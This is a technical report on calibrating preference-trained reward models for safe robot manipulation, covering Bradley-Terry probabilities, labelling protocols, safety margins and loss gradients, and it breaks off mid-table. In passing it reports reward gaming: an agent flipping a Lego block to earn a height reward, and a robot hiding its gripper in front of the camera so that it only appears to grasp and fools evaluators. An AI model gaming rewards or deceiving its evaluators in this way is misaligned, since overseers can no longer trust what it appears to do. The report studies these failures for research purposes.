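# Calibration of learned reward models for safe robot manipulation

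## What a preference-trained reward model is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A reward model is a learned function that scores a robot's trajectory, which is the sequence of states or camera images, with the actions taken, in one execution of a task. It can score each step or the whole trajectory. To train a reward model from preferences, people watch two executions of a task and pick the one they prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until the executions people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The fitted model also gives a probability that a person would choose one execution over another. The model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often people make those choices. For example, among all pairs where the model assigns one execution a 0.8 probability of being chosen, people should choose that execution about 80% of the time.

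The running example is a robot arm that carries an open cup of hot liquid past a seated person and sets it on a table. In one execution, the arm moves slowly and keeps the cup well away from the person. In another, it takes a shorter path, moving quickly and close to the person. Nothing spills in either execution. The slow execution is a *safe trajectory* because it meets a stated safety requirement, here a minimum clearance between the cup and the person. The quick one is a *fast risky trajectory* because it finishes sooner but breaks the requirement. In other tasks, a fast risky trajectory might only make harm more likely. The quick execution is also an *unsafe success* because the cup reached the table, and a check on task completion alone would pass both executions.

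People may well hesitate over this pair. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that when one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which one an annotator should prefer overall. They therefore ask separately about speed, safety and any other criterion the annotator names, rather than asking for a single overall choice, which is more common.

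### Why the reward comes from people's choices

For many manipulation tasks, nobody has a good formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward has to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it isn't clear which. An engineer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the intention, but training then optimises the formula, and the resulting behaviour may not match the intention. DeepMind (2020) described a case in which the designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent got the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of stacking it.

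A minimum clearance for the cup is easy to write down, and engineers do write such rules. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, describes formal specifications that return a margin, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks it, and larger the further it stays from the boundary. But a clearance rule works only as well as the software's estimate of where the cup and the person are. The tilt of the cup and the jerkiness of the motion also matter, as does speed, because the drink goes cold if the arm is very slow. Torne's group make a similar list for setting a table, which includes the placing of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, who may not want a knife pointed at them. Somebody would have to turn each of these concerns into a formula and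 then weigh the formulas against one another. A learned reward is an attempt to skip that work, and the written clearance rule can still serve as an outside check on it.

Inverse reinforcement learning can also recover a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, but someone has to produce the demonstrations, which is hard with a robot that has many joints and a very non-human shape. Comparing two executions is easier, since the annotator only has to recognise the better one. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than they could give one clip an absolute score.

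### From executions to scores, and what the scores are for

Much later work follows the loop that Christiano's group set out in 2017. A policy, the program that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, runs and produces trajectories. Software picks pairs of segments from these trajectories, which in the 2017 experiments were clips of one to two seconds. A person watches both clips and prefers one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. An optimiser then fits the reward model to the recorded choices by minimising the pairwise loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the person's choice. The policy trains on the predicted rewards, and its changed behaviour supplies new pairs. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average query, and the experiments with real human feedback used between 30 minutes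 and five hours of human time. Christiano and his co-authors report that collecting comparisons throughout training, instead of once at the start, kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Adding up the per-step rewards over a trajectory gives its *return*. The difference between the returns of two trajectories is the *score gap* (for a model that scores whole trajectories directly, it is the difference between those scores). The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap into a probability of choice. With $R$ for the return, and in the form that Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use, it is

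$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\beta$, the choice temperature, sets how consistently the annotator is assumed to pick the better trajectory. A gap of zero gives 0.5. As the gap widens in favour of the slow pass, the probability that people choose the slow pass climbs towards 1. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. As with Elo, only the difference counts: adding the same constant to both returns leaves the probability where it was.

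What happens to the scores afterwards varies. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, describe three uses:

- In policy training, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that its expected return goes up.
- In choosing among candidate actions, the policy stays frozen and proposes several actions, the reward model scores the predicted outcome of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.
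- In evaluation, the scores stand in for human judges when engineers compare policies.

Wan and colleagues add the filtering of demonstrations before a policy learns from them.

These uses don't all need the same thing from the model. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and note that selection needs only the order of the candidates, whereas policy training exposes the reward to a policy that optimises against it. An arm choosing between the two cup passes needs the slow one to score higher, by any amount. But an arm that stops and calls for help whenever the probability of an acceptable choice falls below a threshold needs that probability to be about right.

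### Ranking, calibration and the safety of the choices

There are three separate questions to ask about a reward model, because any of these matches can fail. They are whether the model's scores match people's choices, whether those choices match the safety requirement, and whether the scores match the safety requirement. The questions are easy to confuse because, when all goes well, they have the same answer.

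One test of a reward model is whether it ranks a pair of trajectories correctly. For the cup, the slow pass should get the higher return because only it meets the requirement. Where both trajectories are safe, people's preferences are the only standard left. Suppose the model ranks the slow pass higher and gives a 0.99 probability that people will choose it, but only about seven in ten do. The ranking is right, but the probability is much too high. This error would not affect a robot choosing between the two passes, but it might mislead someone deciding which pairs to label next. Methods like the one Zhou and Biyik propose focus their questions where the model is uncertain, so a mistaken 0.99 would make further questions about cups and seated people seem unnecessary.

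A preference-trained reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose the trajectories it favours. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to one trajectory in each of a hundred pairs. Eighty pairs show two ways of putting a cup down, one neater than the other, and people choose as predicted in all of them. The other twenty show a robot carrying a hot drink past a seated person, once slowly and once fast. The model favours the fast pass in all twenty, but people choose the slow one every time. The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 because people chose as predicted in 80 of the 100 pairs, yet it is wrong about every pair in which someone could be scalded. A model that gives 0.5 to every pair is also calibrated if the two trajectories in each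 pair come in random order, even though it can't rank them.

A reward model can predict annotators' choices accurately and still favor unsafe behavior, because annotators can misjudge what is safe. Fitting the model more closely to their choices won't fix this. Suppose annotators compare two videos of a robot arm carrying a hot drink past a person, one fast and one slow. The camera is behind the arm, so the distance between the cup and the person is hard to judge. Nothing spills, the fast pass looks brisk and competent, and eight in ten annotators choose it. A model that gives the fast pass a 0.8 probability of being chosen predicts these annotators exactly. But it ranks the less safe pass higher, and a policy trained on it will learn to carry hot drinks too close to people. A model that ranked the slow pass higher, perhaps because its other training pairs were filmed from a better angle,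 would predict these annotators less accurately but be safer to use.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an actual case close to the camera problem, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the evaluators, and the researchers dealt with that particular case by adding visual cues to the scene. Annotators can also choose badly without being fooled, because some people simply prefer the faster robot.

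A reward model can also be wrong where human judgement is sound. Tian and colleagues filmed a two-armed robot that was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tried gave the execution high rewards.

### What robotics papers mean by "calibrated"

From here on, calibration means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Zhou and Biyik use the word this way and measure calibration on held-out comparisons with two standard scores, expected calibration error and the Brier score. Much of the robotics literature uses the word for something else, so readers can easily misunderstand a claim of "better calibration."

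Tian's group use "calibration" to mean agreement with human rankings. They sum each model's per-step rewards into a return and count how often the returns put two executions in the same order as the human scores do. This calculation uses no probabilities, so it can't show whether a probability is right. For example, multiplying every reward by three leaves the order of the executions unchanged, and so doesn't affect their measure, but it does change the Bradley-Terry probability. With $\beta$ at 1, a gap of 1 between returns gives a probability of about 0.73, while the tripled gap gives about 0.95. At most one of the two models, the original or the rescaled one, can be calibrated in the sense that its probabilities match observed frequencies.

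*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses "calibrated" in yet another sense, to describe features (inputs to the reward) that adjust to context. For example, when a stove is off, the calibrated feature for distance from the stove takes the same value at every distance, because distance then makes no practical difference. One of the paper's simulated tasks resembles the running example: an arm carries a cup of variable fullness, and the cup's angle should matter more the fuller it is. Such features seem desirable in a reward model for hot drinks, but a model that uses them can still produce probabilities that are far too confident.

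Some researchers use "calibrated" more loosely. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents a training method in which preferences derived from human interventions adjust the learning of the policy and the critic, the network that estimates how well the policy is doing. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write of "better-calibrated rewards" when they explain how comparisons put different trajectories into a consistent order. In failure detection, "calibrated" often describes an alarm threshold that engineers have set using past executions. The quickest way to tell which sense is meant is to check whether the researchers compared probabilities with frequencies. If they didn't, the result concerns some other property.

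### From paired comparisons to general-purpose reward models

The statistics behind these reward models date back to the 1920s, when Ernst Zermelo studied the model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Work on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings goes back to at least 2011. The early systems were small, and some of the closest forerunners of the 2017 method handled continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features.

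In 2017, Christiano's group replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and moved to simulated robots and Atari games, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The robots mostly learned to move around, so the results are evidence about locomotion and games, and provide little direct evidence about a real arm near a person. Later methods needed fewer labels. PEBBLE reduced the number by pre-training the policy without supervision and relabelling its stored experience each time the reward model changed.

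All of these fitted a new reward for each task. The general-purpose robot reward models of 2025 and 2026, among them ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and Robometer, take video and a task description, and score many tasks with one network. They don't all output the same kind of quantity. Liang and colleagues' survey sorts such models by what they estimate: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, how much time or reward is still to come, or some mixture of these. A model of progress or success doesn't automatically provide a Bradley-Terry probability. For example, Tian's group class ReWiND as preference-based, but the loss they give for it trains the model to output the fraction of time elapsed in expert videos and zero in altered ones.

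Robometer does output a preference probability, but doesn't compute it from a score gap. One part of the network estimates progress frame by frame from a single video. Another part reads two videos together and returns the probability that one completes the task better. Checking the calibration of that probability therefore reveals nothing definite about the progress scores, which are what a policy would train on. The designers cut both videos to eight frames so that the network can't use length as a stand-in for quality. This precaution is reasonable, but in the cup example it also hides how long each pass took, and a brief near miss could fall between two frames. The designers built the training pairs without new human labels by setting expert executions against failed ones, pairing a video with the wrong instruction, and playing stretches of successful videos backwards.

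## Choosing and labelling the pairs of trajectories

Whoever builds a preference dataset decides which trajectories people compare and what to ask about them. If no pair shows a cup passing too close to someone, the labels contain nothing about clearance, and any reward the model assigns to clearance is a guess. These decisions also determine which calibration tests are possible later, because a test needs a record of what people chose and how often.

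### Stating what counts as unsafe

Someone has to state the requirements that a safe trajectory must meet, preferably in numbers that a program can check. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets eight families of requirement for two existing collections of simulated tasks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchens). Three limit contact forces, and the others limit how far the robot may shift objects it wasn't asked to move, how far a carried object may tilt, how far it may slip in the gripper, the torque on the robot's joints, and contact between parts of the arm. For example, a contact force may not exceed 200 newtons, an object that should stay still may not move more than 5 mm, and a carried object may not tilt more than 15°. The limits come from safety standards, hardware data and earlier benchmarks, not from the behaviour of the robots under test.

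Each requirement returns a margin, which for tilt is 15° minus the largest tilt during transport. A trajectory $\tau$ is safe on task $q$ if its smallest margin is not negative:

$$\min_{\phi \in A_q} \rho(\phi, \tau) \ge 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the margin and $A_q$ is the set of requirements that apply to the task. For example, a requirement to keep a bottle upright doesn't apply when the robot has to tilt the bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

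If the limit is 200 newtons, a yes/no verdict is the same for a contact of 201 newtons as for one of 500. Fan's group therefore also compute a depth between 0 and 1. They divide the size of the violation by the distance between the limit and a "severe" level, usually twice the limit, and cap the result at 1. The 201-newton contact gets 0.005 and the 500-newton contact gets 1. The depth helps when both trajectories in a pair are unsafe and someone has to decide which is worse.

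The tilt requirement suits the open cup, but none of the eight requirements covers clearance from a person, because the simulated scenes contain no people. Someone building the hot-drink robot would have to add a clearance requirement, and choosing the minimum distance would probably be the hard part. When Fan and colleagues tried adding a requirement of their own, rescoring 600 stored episodes took only 1.3 seconds, but they left it out of the official score because they couldn't find a defensible source for its threshold.

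When the danger arises during execution also matters. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks and sorted them by the earliest point at which safety should change what the robot does. In 27 tasks, the hazard is present at the start, as when a robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. In 40, it arises during the motion, as with the cup's clearance. In the other 30, it remains after the motion, as when a bottle stands too near the edge of a shelf, so the simulation runs for five more seconds after the task is complete.

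How the videos are cut affects what annotators can judge. A two-second clip could show a cup landing neatly on the table but leave out its pass by a person's face. Even a complete video won't show every violation. Fan and colleagues found that in LIBERO a force violation typically lasted a single control step, whereas objects stayed tilted or displaced for dozens of steps. Annotators can judge a tilted cup by eye, but labelling a brief hard knock requires data from a force sensor or the simulator.

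### How often a completed task hides a violation

Unsafe successes are common enough that a builder can usually find them. Fifteen of the policies that Fan's group ran on LIBERO completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet violated a requirement in 18–28% of executions. In the RoboCasa-365 kitchens, 38–56% of successful executions were unsafe, depending on the policy. In a small trial on a real arm, labelled from video, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe. In all four, an object slipped or fell early but still ended up in the box.

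Luo and colleagues report a much higher figure. Their four policies completed 33.74% of executions under ordinary instructions, and 70.84% of those successes were unsafe. Adding a general request to be safe lowered that share only to 69.98%. But they designed every task to contain a tempting unsafe shortcut, so the figure measures how policies behave when a shortcut exists and is little evidence of how often one exists in a real kitchen. All of these rates also depend on the limits chosen, since a 5 mm limit on bystander objects counts many nudges that nobody would mind.

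Some tasks don't yield a useful pair. In one kitchen task, which moves an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful execution by every policy broke a requirement. The task may be impossible without the contact that breaks the requirement, or the limit may be wrong for this task. Either way, there is no safe success to compare with the unsafe ones, so it is better to check for this before hiring annotators. Luo's group kept a task only if they could complete it safely.

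Safety labels assigned by a program can be wrong. Luo and colleagues compared their program's labels for 240 executions with the judgements of people who watched the videos. The reviewers agreed that about 96% of the executions the program flagged were unsafe, and the program flagged about 99% of those the reviewers called unsafe. That is good agreement, but both the program and the reviewers could miss something, and the reviewers couldn't reliably see brief contacts or small gaps.

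Fan's group then tested whether such labels are useful for training. They ran one policy eight times from each of 200 starting states. Of the 1,600 executions, 1,577 succeeded, and 202 of those successes were unsafe. They paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state, which gave 607 pairs, and marked the safe one in each pair as preferred. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from the pairs without fitting a separate reward model, raised the share of safe executions from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. Task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

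The pairs clearly carried information that task success could not, since both executions in each pair had succeeded. It is less clear how much better they are than simpler methods, because the best variant of training the policy to imitate its own successes reached 88.0%, while the weakest of the three preference runs reached 88.5%. The experiment covers one policy on ten tasks, where nearly all the violations were nudged objects. It produced no preference probabilities, so it provides no evidence about calibration. The pairing rule did not require the unsafe execution to be the faster one, so a builder who wants safe-versus-fast pairs would also need to compare finishing times.

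### Getting unsafe examples without hurting anyone

A reward model needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good, but collecting them should not put people at risk. The easiest source is the log of past failures. Builders can also stage less harmful versions of a failure. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, suggest letting a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Where the real failure would be catastrophic, such as a car going over a cliff, they treat being close to the edge as unsafe, so that no one has to record a fall. For a robot carrying hot coffee near a seated person, builders could use cold water and a mannequin.

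Simulation allows many more attempts, and running the same scene repeatedly, as Fan and colleagues did, gives pairs that differ only in what the robot did. But their simulator resolves contact once per time step and smooths out short impacts, so its forces may be inaccurate.

People can also label trajectories that never happened. ReQueST, a method from 2019, uses old recordings to train a model that predicts the results of actions, and then uses that model as a simulator. It searches for the hypothetical trajectories whose labels would be most informative for the reward model, collects those labels, refits the reward model and repeats the process. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how long the search takes in a simulated car-racing game. One 50-step segment took more than three minutes to generate, so a person labelling the 75 segments in their best-performing run would have had to wait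 about four hours in total.

Their own method replaces the search with a person who drives inside the learned simulator and leaves the road on purpose. This clearly saves time, and ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough. With the same kind of labels, the cars trained this way scored somewhat higher than ReQueST's, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06), and they left the road about as often.

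A learned simulator can also produce visual artefacts. Two people independently labelled 600 pairs of these simulated clips, and both skipped 172 of them, partly because of such artefacts. These would be a more serious problem for the cup than in a racing game, because an artefact could easily appear in the few centimetres between the cup and the person, which the annotator most needs to see. Kazantzidis's group tested the approach only on simulated cars, so how well it would work on a robot arm is unknown.

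Whatever the source of the trajectories, it helps if the two in a pair differ mainly in the feature being judged. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, generated 50,000 simulated arm movements by taking 5,000 combinations of start and goal and bending the path between them in ten random ways. One of their scenes resembles the running example: an arm carries a coffee cup near a laptop and a person. Varying only the path isn't enough here, though. If every wide pass in the dataset is slow and every close pass is fast, we can't tell from people's choices whether they were rewarding the clearance or the slowness. A reward model could learn that slow is good, and then give a high reward to a cup that moves slowly but too close to someone. Replaying each path at two speeds gives slow close passes and fast wide ones, and pairs that include them let us distinguish the two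 explanations.

### Three ways to ask about the same pair

Suppose an annotator watches the two cup passes. The slow one keeps its distance and the fast one comes too close, but both put the cup down equally neatly. The annotator sees that the fast pass is dangerous but, being in a hurry, prefers it overall. The label in the dataset is the loss's target probability that the slow pass is preferred, and it depends on what the annotator is asked.

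| Question | Annotator's answers | Label for the slow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | The fast one | 0 |
| Which is better on each named dimension? | Safety: the slow one. Speed: the fast one. Placement: equal | 1 for safety, 0 for speed, none for placement |
| Is each one safe? If both are, which is better? | Slow: yes. Fast: no | 1, with no question about preference |

The second row follows Torne and colleagues' Freeform Preference Learning, which trains one reward model to score a trajectory on whichever dimension is named in its text input. For a task in which a robot puts toast on a plate, annotators compared 295 pairs of full videos and used 41 different names for the dimensions they judged. Each label took a little over half as long to collect as a single overall choice, because annotators watched each pair once and answered about five questions about it.

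The last row is the protocol of Kazantzidis's group. If exactly one clip is safe, it is automatically preferred, with a label of 1. If both are safe, the annotator chooses, and the preferred clip gets 0.75 and the other 0.25. If both are unsafe, each gets 0.5. So if the fast pass moved outwards until it respected the clearance, the same hurried annotator would give the slow pass a label of 0.25, whereas the overall question would still give it 0. When several hazards are possible, the most serious one present determines the label. Yes/no safety answers can also fix a zero point for the return that separates safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

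Both alternatives did better than the overall question in their own experiments. On four tasks with a real arm (placing a cube, folding shorts, plating toast and laying a table), policies trained on separate dimensions succeeded in 75% of trials on average, compared with 34% for policies trained on overall choices with a similar number of labels. Clearance from a person wasn't measured in any of them, so the result favours detailed questions but doesn't show that they make robots safer around people.

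The racing experiments did measure safety. After 500 answers per method, cars trained with the safety questions spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. The cars trained with the safety questions also covered less track than cars trained on preferences with ties allowed, mostly because they slowed down for bends. The safety questions added less than a second to the average answer, which took about eight seconds.

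The safety-first protocol creates a problem for calibration because its designers chose the value 0.75 rather than measuring how many people preferred the clip. If everyone prefers the neater of two safe ways of putting a cup down, the observed frequency is 1, but a model that fits its labels perfectly gives 0.75. The hurried annotator example shows the opposite error, because the slow pass is labelled 1 by rule, whatever people would have chosen. A model trained this way may well be the better one to put on a robot, but nobody should treat its output as the probability that a person will choose the slow pass, at least until someone has compared it with actual choices.

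Separate dimensions avoid this problem, since each label records a real answer and the probabilities for safety and speed can be checked separately. But they don't give a probability for the overall choice. Torne's group never merge the scores into one reward, and instead give the policy a target score for each dimension. Someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety, and that is now the person who sets the targets.

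### Ties, repeated labels and context

Annotators often find two trajectories equally good, and published methods handle these ties differently. Torne and colleagues drop the label for that dimension. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues label ties 0.5 and give them an adjustable weight in the loss. Kazantzidis and colleagues also use 0.5, but add a separate "skip" button for clips that are too unclear to judge. The skip button is worth copying because it separates judgments that two trajectories are equally good from skips, which mostly reflect problems with the video.

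Dropping ties changes what the probability means. If 40 of 100 people call the two passes equal, 42 choose the slow one and 18 the fast one, the slow pass wins 70% of the decided votes but only 42% of all answers. Either figure can be the standard for calibration, as long as training and testing use the same one. Labelling two unsafe clips 0.5 treats them as equally bad, even if the cup is 10 cm from a face in one and brushes a sleeve in the other. The builder could rank such clips by the depth of the violation, if willing to let a formula decide.

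Comparing two people's labels shows how much the answers depend on the labeller. Of the 600 racing pairs that both people labelled, 325 involved at least one unsafe clip. When both gave an answer, they disagreed on 6 of 293 such pairs (about 2%), compared with 22 of 97 pairs in which both clips were safe (about 23%). They also differed about safety in ways the 2% leaves out. On the other 32 pairs with an unsafe clip, one person answered and the other skipped. The hard cases were mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe, such as a car that drove close to the grass or veered towards it and corrected. The second labeller tended to call those safe, and the car trained on those labels drove near the edge slightly more often. A cup that passes just inside the minimum clearance is similarly hard to judge.

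Mistakes about safety are also especially damaging. In the racing game, the safety-first protocol still worked reasonably well when Kazantzidis's group corrupted 60% of the answers on pairs where both clips were safe. On pairs with an unsafe clip, it worked to some extent with 10% of the answers corrupted and failed beyond 15%. If there is only enough money to label some pairs twice, they should be the pairs in which one trajectory may be unsafe.

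People may judge the same motion differently depending on context, accepting a close pass with an empty cup but not with a full cup of hot coffee. Forsey-Smerek's group address this by showing people two states of the scene and asking in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop, or whether it respects the feature equally in both. In their in-person study with 12 participants, people taught the robot their own context-dependent preferences, which varied from person to person. Twelve people are too few to show how common any preference is, but the variation matters for calibration. A pooled 0.7 might mean that seven people in ten always want the wide pass, or that everyone wants it when the cup is full. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record who answered and what was in the cup, and make sure the video shows the cup's contents.

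Builders can also let the robot pick its questions. Merker's group start from a person's demonstrations and use an earlier method to detect which features the person neglected, for example distance from the human. The system then chooses pairs that differ in those features and tells the annotator to concentrate on them. The model of the answer changes accordingly:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,\big(\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big)\right)}$$

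where $\phi_l$ is the total of feature $l$ over the trajectory, $w_l$ is its weight in the reward, and $\beta_l$ is a separate choice temperature for each feature. Features outside the explanation get $\beta_l = 0$, which removes them from the predicted answer. In simulation, starting from the corrected beliefs beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, Merker and colleagues found that the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the recovered reward significantly, and that the two worked better together.

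The answers to such questions are useful for learning a reward but poor for checking its probabilities. Someone told to focus on distance from the person will pick the slow pass, but may pick the fast one when asked only which is better. The pairs are also unusual because the system selected them to be informative.

### Pairs to set aside for calibration

A builder who wants to measure calibration later should therefore set aside some pairs from the start, draw them at random from the situations the robot will meet, and ask every labeller the same plain question. The order within each pair should be random on the screen, because people may favour the video on the left, and also in the file. If the file always lists the preferred trajectory first, which would be a natural way to store Fan's 607 pairs, every recorded answer is 1 and a model that always outputs 1 looks perfect. The order also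 affects the expected calibration error.

Several people should label at least some of these pairs, and the dataset should keep every vote. One label per pair is enough to compare the model's average probabilities with average frequencies over a large set. But it can't show whether a frequency of 0.7 means that people split seven to three on each pair, or that they agree unanimously on every pair and contradict the model on three in ten. Storing only the majority vote turns a seven-to-three split into a 1, and a model trained on such labels will be overconfident about what any one person will choose.

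The set also needs enough pairs that put a safe trajectory against a fast risky one, or the easy pairs will hide the model's errors on these. If people choose the safe trajectory 80% of the time, 25 independent pairs are enough to estimate that frequency to within about 16 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 100 pairs to within about 8. Pairs that share a trajectory are not independent. In Fan's data, all 607 pairs draw on just 170 unsafe executions, so each execution appears in three or four pairs on average. If a random split puts some of an execution's pairs in training and others in the test set, the model has already seen one of the two trajectories in each of those test pairs. Fan and colleagues avoided this by using different starting states for training and testing, and splitting a preference dataset by scene works the same way.

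## How the pairwise loss produces a probability that the safe trajectory wins

The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and minimizing the pairwise loss fits the scores to the recorded choices. Both calculations are simple enough to do by hand for the two cup passes.

### From scores to a probability

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. The chance that a judge picks item $A$ over item $B$ is $A$'s share of their combined strength:

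$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the usual derivation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, writes each strength as the exponential of a score. Putting $p = e^{\beta R}$ and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_A$ gives the formula from the start of this report:

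$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = R(A) - R(B)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the slow pass 0.3 at each of its ten steps and the fast pass 0.2 at each of its five. The returns are 3.0 and 1.0, so the score gap $\Delta$ is 2.0. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability that a person chooses the slow pass is 0.88, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. Each further unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

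Score gaps add up, so the builder can test whether the model fits people's choices. Suppose 80% of people choose the slow pass over one of medium speed, and 80% choose the medium pass over the fast one. Each frequency corresponds to a gap of 1.39, so the gap between slow and fast must be 2.77, which means 94% should choose the slow pass over the fast one. If only 85% do, as can happen when annotators weigh risk differently, no set of scores matches all three frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a more complex process, useful because it leads to a simple loss.

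### What one training step does

For a pair with label $y$, which is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$ and something in between for a tie or a soft label, the pairwise loss is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

where $P$ is short for $P(A \succ B)$ and the logarithm is the natural one. Minimising the total over all pairs amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. At a gap of 2.0, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose the slow pass and 2.13 if they chose the fast one.

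The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R(A)} = \beta\,(P - y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R(B)} = -\beta\,(P - y)$$

Gradient descent on the loss raises the chosen trajectory's score and lowers the other's. When the label is 0 or 1, the gradient for each score has magnitude $\beta$ times the probability that the model gave to the rejected trajectory. The model gave the slow pass a probability of 0.88 and the fast pass 0.12, so the gradient is about seven times as large if the person chose the fast pass as if they chose the slow one, and it has the opposite sign.

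When the score is a sum of per-step rewards, the loss has the same gradient with respect to every step's reward in a trajectory. Suppose the model stores a separate reward for each of the fifteen steps and uses a learning rate of 0.1. Choosing the slow pass once raises each of its ten rewards by 0.012 and lowers each of the fast pass's five rewards by 0.012. The returns become 3.12 and 0.94, and the probability rises from 0.88 to 0.90. Choosing the fast pass instead would have lowered the probability to 0.66. In either case, the slow pass's return changes twice as much as the fast pass's because it has twice as many steps.

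A real network shares its weights $\theta$ across all steps, and the slope for the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \beta\,(P - y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta R(A) - \nabla_\theta R(B)\big)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two trajectories have in common. If both passes begin with the same grasp of the cup, the grasp has no effect on the update. But the label doesn't mark which of the remaining differences mattered to the labeler, so the update pushes the reward equally at the moment the cup passes someone's face and the moment it touches the table. The reward for being close to a person falls relative to the rest only over many pairs, as close passes keep appearing in the losing trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that assigning credit to individual steps is harder with full trajectories than with short segments.

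If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as clearance and speed, training with the pairwise loss reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' features. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) traces this version back to 1973.

### Why choices don't reveal the scale

$\beta$ and the scores appear in the probability formula only as a product. In the cup example, doubling $\beta$ raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, and doubling every reward instead has the same effect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) leaves the temperature out of its formulas for this reason. We cannot tell from choices alone whether an annotator is consistent and sees a small difference between the passes, or is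 erratic and sees a large one.

Builders can set $\beta$ to 1 and let the network learn the scale of the rewards. That scale then determines how strongly a difference in returns affects the predicted probability, as $\beta$ otherwise would. If the slow pass has a return of 3.0 and the alternative has 1.0, the model predicts that 88% of people will choose the slow pass. To estimate $\beta$ separately, the builder has to fix the reward scale another way, for example by requiring the vector of feature weights to have length 1. Without such a constraint, even data from two annotators who share the same reward can show only the ratio of their $\beta$ values.

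Multiplying every learned reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy maximises the learned return. The scale does matter when the objective includes another term. If an engineer adds a fixed penalty for contact force, doubling the scale of the learned reward halves the penalty's weight relative to that reward, even though the model fits the same choices equally well with $\beta$ halved. The predicted probabilities also depend on the scale, and temperature scaling corrects them after training by resetting it.

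### How correct rankings become overconfident probabilities

If the reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, and each pair has one label, a 1 for the trajectory the person chose, then doubling all the rewards doubles the gap between the two trajectories' rewards and lowers the loss on every pair. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero without reaching it, so no finite set of rewards minimizes the loss. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) makes this point about language models, arguing that a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap and therefore makes training prone to overfitting.

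Repeated labels change the picture if they disagree. Let ten people compare the two cup passes, and let eight of them choose the slow one. The average loss is

$$-0.8 \log P - 0.2 \log (1-P)$$

which is lowest at $P = 0.8$. With $\beta$ at 1, the gap there is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

| Score gap | Probability of the slow pass | Loss with one label, for the slow pass | Average loss when 8 of 10 choose the slow pass |
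|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.513 |
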